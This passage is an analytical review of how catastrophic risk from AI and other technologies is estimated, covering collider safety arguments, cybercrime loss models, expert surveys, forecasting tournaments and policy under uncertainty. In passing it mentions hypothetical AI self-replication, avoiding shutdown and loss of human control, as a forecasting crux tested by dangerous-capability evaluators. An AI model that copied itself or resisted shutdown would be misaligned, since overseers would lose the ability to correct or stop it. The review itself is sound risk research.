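Their main case is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, a safety analysis considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps, and if each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%.

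Ord and colleagues also say that Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument, since it left out the selection effect of our own survival. If Thomas is right about that effect, leaving it out was not a flaw and the published correction was mistaken, which is also a reason to doubt how reliable such arguments are.

For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, physicists had to consider whether it could make dangerous black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should still carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense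 stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail would be one in a million. Arguments that rely on the same theory are less independent, so they give less protection.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said at a conference that it was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times as high.

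The weak point in all these calculations is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues accept nobody has much idea of. They calculate that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the CERN collider, and only one safety argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, this chance would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody has justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in a safety argument leave its conclusion true. An error about how black holes evaporate, for example, would not by itself make them dangerous. That seems a fair reason to put the chance well below 0.15%, though not as low as 10⁻⁴⁰.

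Possible errors in an argument matter much less when its estimate is not tiny, and they can move the estimate either way. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% is badly mistaken. If the risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls to 4.2%, and if it is 20%, the estimate rises to 8%. The formula therefore hardly affects the dispute between people who put the risk from AI at 2% and at 10%, but it is a strong objection to any chain of reasoning meant to show that the risk is one in a million.

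### Does AI have a theory to reason from?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that people can sometimes deduce a probability from a model of how things work. In its example, Sherlock Holmes can give exact odds of catching a thief because he knows that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Deduction also helps with asteroids, because an impact is a purely physical event. AI risk depends on technical progress and how people govern it, and no theory predicts either. Some researchers have tried to calculate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. The essay argues that this assumption is far weaker than anything in asteroid science, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control. The essay also points out that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong,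 so anyone who uses Ord's formula has to guess that probability.

This is correct, so nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way Bethe calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But decisions may not have to wait for such a theory. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from other risks only in degree. The engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch had no large trials to rely on either, and people must often decide using rough and contested judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. Those engineers did, however, have damaged seals from earlier flights and some knowledge of how rubber behaves in the cold. So far, there is less evidence of either kind about loss of control over AI.

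The Shuttle and the reactors also had a fixed set of parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says that the method needs substantial changes because AI systems adapt to new situations and are hard to inspect, so an analyst cannot list their possible failures in advance, as one can for valves and pumps. Under its framework, the analyst works systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and traces how each could lead to harm. The results are broad bands of risk with the assumptions written down, instead of single probabilities.

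### Recent models of AI-enabled cybercrime

The most detailed quantitative models so far deal with crime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they estimated the expected loss per year as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

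They calculated the chance that an attack would succeed by dividing it into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assuming the attacker has to succeed at every stage. They then asked how each number would change if the attacker had AI of a given ability.

| Input | Where it comes from | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks to model | The researchers and four security experts | Judged |
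| Numbers of attackers and attacks, success rates and damage without AI | Police and industry data and case studies, with an expert's corrections | Partly measured |
| AI's skill at hacking | Scores on two sets of test problems | Measured |
| How much a given score changes each number | Nine experts for one kind of attack, and a language model playing five experts for all nine | Judged |

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine cases and lowered it for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the original data, which lowers an average that depends on a few enormous losses. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts expected much larger increases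 than the simulated experts, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The test scores are the only input that researchers measured directly, and someone has to judge what they mean for crime before the models can use them. Some of those judgements are weakly supported. For example, there was no suitable test of an AI system's ability to deceive people, so the models estimate its help with phishing from its hacking scores. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, and because anyone can rerun the models when the scores improve, as they have since.

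These models are prone to the same two errors as Carlsmith's argument. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. But a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links soon becomes laborious, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by making each stage depend on the previous one and on the AI system's test score. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model covers only the scenarios someone chose, so its total may be a lower bound. They add that loss of control has no historical cases to suggest which scenarios to include.

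Insurers can eventually compare flood models with real floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe in this way before the event it is meant to prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as testing one component at a time, seeing whether small changes in the inputs overturn the result, and comparing several models with different structures. Murray and colleagues' models are easier to check than most because they cover cybercrime, which happens every day. For the same reason, they are only indirect evidence about catastrophe. They measure harm in dollars per year, and their scenarios all involve human criminals or spies who stay in control of the AI.

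### How the methods compare

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020). They rated each method by how well it uses the available evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy. No method was best on all four criteria. The doomsday argument and similar reasoning scored very low on everything except ease of use. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured expert judgement more, and complained that people still cite badly made estimates when better ones exist.

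Anyone can follow a calculation that breaks a risk into a chain of steps, but Beard and colleagues warn that this clarity does not make the result objective. Their best example concerns laboratories that make influenza viruses more transmissible. Two teams used the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and the infection then escapes into the population. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory does such work. Ron Fouchier, who did such work himself, put it at less than 1 in 33 billion, largely because he assumed that extra precautions would greatly reduce the probability of each step. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, even though laboratories report infections and so there are records for these steps.

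Whether such disagreement matters depends on what the estimate is for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that someone who only wants to set priorities needs to know which risk is larger, but often doesn't need an accurate figure for either. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models may give very different losses but the same ranking of remedies. In a chain like Carlsmith's, halving the probability of any one step halves the result if the other steps stay the same. Readers who arrive at 1.8% and 12% can therefore agree that a safeguard that halves the probability of the fifth premise is better than one that cuts the fourth by a tenth. They may still disagree about how much to spend on the first safeguard, because it removes 0.9 percentage points of risk on one estimate and 6 on the other.

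## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Carlsmith chose the probabilities for his six premises himself, and his answer changed with his mood. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge, so that the result depends less on any one of them. It can correct misunderstandings and expose careless guesses, but it can't supply evidence that none of the participants has.

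### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest procedure is to send many people the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. When the audience of a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question, the median was about 50%. The wording and the date differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

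Surveys have a milder form of this problem, because only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. If 30% of all researchers were worried about extinction and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 46% of the replies. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts hid the topic in its invitations, paid people to take part, sent many reminders, and wrote to every author it could reach from a set of leading publications. Hiding the topic probably helps most, since people can't base their decision to reply on a topic they don't know. But it doesn't address selection into the field itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

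The wording of a question affects the answers too. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Answers also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey one year before.

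### Very small probabilities

The largest known framing effect is on estimates of tiny risks. In one survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. For example, a million times lower than 5% is 1 in 20 million.

Readers discussed the result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One suggested that people mostly see percentages for fairly likely events, such as election results, and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning a lottery. Someone who only wants to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely might then write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. Another reader suspected that the examples of rare events shown with the question had affected the answers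 more than the odds format had.

An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most had already thought about the risks, and for practised forecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, a median of 3% or 5% could depend a good deal on the percentage format.

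### Delphi rounds

A Delphi study repeats a survey in rounds. Participants answer anonymously and give reasons, then see the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with prominent people, and sharing reasons can show that two experts have understood a question differently.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to have catastrophic results by late 2030. When they assumed that organisations would add no new safeguards, their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When they assumed practical safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks.

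The threshold for "catastrophic" was low here, since it could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The format may also have raised the estimates. The experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and a person with no idea would put 20% on each. In experiments, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people lean towards an even spread, whatever the categories are.

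The answers are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and six more each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 89%. The real risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong to at least two of the categories. The total implied by the experts' answers is therefore lower than 89%, but we can't tell from the answers how much lower. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

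Researchers who build risk models often use a shorter variant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the true value. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less overconfident. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on, participants worried that few people know both AI development and the field at risk, such as biology. Some wanted to try language models in place of experts, although one such method had been validated only on well-defined tasks such as classifying patients.

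### Cooke's test questions

Most of these studies give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

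To measure how far an expert departs from this, Cooke calculates

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where n is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell into band i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. He then uses the chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical tool, to find the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by another that rewards narrow ranges, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

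Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, the true answers fall into the four bands 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which exactly matches the expected counts, so the formula gives 0 and the calibration score is 1. For the second, five true answers fall into each band, so the formula gives 20.4 and the score is about 0.00014. The second expert's ranges were far too narrow, so their opinion will get very little weight.

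Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. An analyst can test a volcanologist on past eruptions. Test questions about AI would have to be about things like benchmark scores or the number of reported incidents, and an expert could predict those well without knowing whether people could regain control of a system that had escaped.

### Tournaments and reciprocal scoring

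Forecasting tournaments also measure performance, but on events that have not happened yet. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Superforecasters are people researchers selected for their record in such tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

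*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) considers ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasts can take decades to score and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones. One alternative is to score people on how well they predict each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides good forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for getting close to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, your best strategy is to look for the right answer.

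This can go wrong in several ways. Participants could all match each other by lazily answering zero, so they have to believe that some of the others will make a serious effort. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence they think the other group lacks. Larger groups reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%.

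Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

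The experiment supports the method for questions that diligent people can research. But if the people a forecaster is trying to match share a mistaken belief, the forecaster scores best by repeating it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction from AI. They add that once a tournament has published its medians, forecasters in the next one can score well by staying close to those medians.

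### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone and then in teams. They exchanged written arguments and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for AI, where "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

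| AI causes | By | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

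The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

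Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would never get feedback that could embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some participants offered simpler explanations. They had communicated through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject by then.

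Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The fifth of AI experts who did best at this put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, but that group contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. The result is weak evidence for the lower figures.

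A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. If nearly all the risk comes from AGI, the superforecasters gave AGI only about a 22% chance of arriving by 2070. A superforecaster who now thinks AGI is almost certain by then, but hasn't changed any other view, should raise the estimate about fourfold.

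### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The sceptics typically put in 80 hours and the worried experts 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

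Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap.

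The sceptics said that finding such abilities would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance that testers would find them. If testers found nothing, then to be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance on nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their probabilities of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

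The two groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Their judgements therefore reflected the same dispute about reference classes, and eight weeks of discussion did not settle it. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the study argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs such an argument, whereas someone who expects continuity can cite the historical record. This may be right, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

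### How the forecasts had done by 2025

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. These are the probabilities that they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
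| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined likelihood ratio in favour of the experts would be about 65. But the same general improvement in AI models led to all four, so the true ratio is probably closer to three. That is some reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will progress, but very little reason to trust them more about what it will do.

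Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Perhaps experts in many fields expect their own technology to advance quickly, and the AI experts happened to be in a field where it did.

The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and they would fail badly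 in a year when a trend broke.

The forecasters who were most accurate on short-run questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-run risk than the others. With only 38 questions, a weak relation could have gone unnoticed, but so far nobody can use the tournament's results to decide between 0.38% and 3%.

### The panel of May and June 2026

The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 asked about a global catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe:

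| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and ignores everything in between would estimate a 6% risk from AI by 2100. Given AI's recent progress, the slow scenario should probably get less than half the weight. But the panel's definition of rapid progress also includes physical work, where AI has further to go.

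The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same outcome without assuming rapid progress. The two studies recruited different people, so the panel's lower figure does not mean that experts have become less worried. Superforecasters do not generally dismiss AI risk. Their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

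The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from a month earlier. Both groups predicted larger effects of AI on society by 2040 than they had nine months before, and superforecasters' predictions rose more. Progress was still faster than some of these forecasts. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, an AI model would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take people about three and a half hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes.

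The panel's medians also hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 81%.

### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of AI risk, because you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability, but G never goes below 1%. The forecasters are graded by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate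 that each would need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. With the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability p below 1%. Writing ε for the 1% minimum, F's expected advantage on such an event is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

Averaged over all events, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. The number of forecasts needed is

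1.645² × (variance of the difference between their scores) / (average advantage)²

where 1.645 is the figure that corresponds to a 95% chance. In the essay, F and G forecast different events. Each person's score then depends heavily on which of their events happen, and the variance is about 0.5. The formula gives about 2 billion forecasts each. Narayanan and Kapoor get a smaller number because they estimate only the order of magnitude and leave out the constants.

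But if F and G answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels. They give identical forecasts on 99 events out of 100, so the variance of the difference falls to about 0.000025, and the formula gives roughly 100,000 forecasts. The number also falls to around 100,000 with the Brier score. Only about a thousand of these forecasts concern events with a probability below 1%. F and G agree on the rest, so an organiser could leave those out and ask a thousand questions about unlikely events.

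Extreme exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that 1% was too high. Asking a thousand questions about rare events would be a far larger project than the 2022 tournament, but feasible. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

Passing such a test would still be little evidence that a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe is accurate. The thousand unlikely events would be things like coups, bank failures and earthquakes, most of which have usable base rates. A forecaster could estimate those perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about AI catastrophe, which has different causes and no agreed base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately, using the example of an accurate election forecaster who announces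 that aliens will land within a year. This is the better argument, because testing forecasters on more ordinary questions would not resolve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the log score encourages people to report the higher end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that happens. But the penalty for a small nonzero probability is finite. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.4%, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They think the median, 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by the forecaster's belief. But 3.4% is the correct probability for someone who has to bet on the event, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

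### Can such numbers justify costly policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly on political grounds. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that relies on a probability has to explain where it came from. They argue that no past cases, theory or record of successful forecasts supports any particular probability of AI catastrophe. In their view, a government therefore can't use one to justify restrictions such as stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as research, or to companies using the forecasts.

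The requirement to give reasons is sound, and it is a strong argument against simply quoting a survey median. But a decision to leave AI unrestricted also depends on an estimate that the risk is too small to justify restrictions. Reasonable people can reject that estimate too, and they will bear the consequences if it is wrong. Because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, they leave aside how forecasters might underestimate the risk. Governments do not always assign the burden this way. A company must show that a new drug or nuclear reactor is reasonably safe before it can sell the drug or run the reactor.

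A government deciding on a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the risk of catastrophe. It can't learn this from the overall probability of catastrophe, even an accurate one. One commenter on the essay observed that a forecast of AI risk already includes guesses about how people will respond. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected engineers to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be low, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission.

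Asking for the risk with the policy and the risk without it does not quite solve this. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when deaths are rising. A forecaster might therefore predict more deaths with a mandate, even while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, governments are more likely to restrict AI after something has gone wrong. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. The panel's figures for slow and rapid progress have the same weakness. They do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, because a world of rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as more intense rivalry between states.

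### Deciding with a range

A government can also use a range of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 10%, instead of a single number. This approach, called imprecise probability, treats every value in the range as reasonable. If one option is better than another at every value, the government should choose it, and people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the decision.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth, the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and the government will pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. If the risk is 0.1%, the measure prevents 80,000 expected deaths and is worth $80 billion. If the risk is 10%, the measure is worth $8 trillion.

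| Cost of the measure | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $10 trillion | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The range is enough to decide the first and last cases. In the middle case, the measure is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1.25%, so the debate can focus on whether it is. Some theorists recommend judging each option by its worst expected result anywhere in the range. Under this rule the government would pay the trillion dollars, because the worst results occur at 10%. But the decision would then depend entirely on the highest value in the range, and anyone who persuaded the government to include a higher one could justify almost any expense.

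The lowest value matters just as much for the cheap measure. If one in a million also counts as reasonable, the measure might prevent only 80 expected deaths, and $20 billion would be too much to spend. A sceptic can fairly ask what makes 0.1% the minimum, so ranges don't remove the need for evidence, although it is easier to defend a claim that the risk exceeds 0.1% than one that it is 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the question of the minimum by favouring policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics would qualify. The disagreement is about measures that are worth their cost only if the risk is substantial.

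Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two estimates with the same value can deserve different responses. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move an estimate. If a year of testing would probably show whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%, a government could take the cheap measure now, prepare the expensive one, and wait. However, participants in the adversarial collaboration expected even the answers to their best questions for 2030 to change their views very little.
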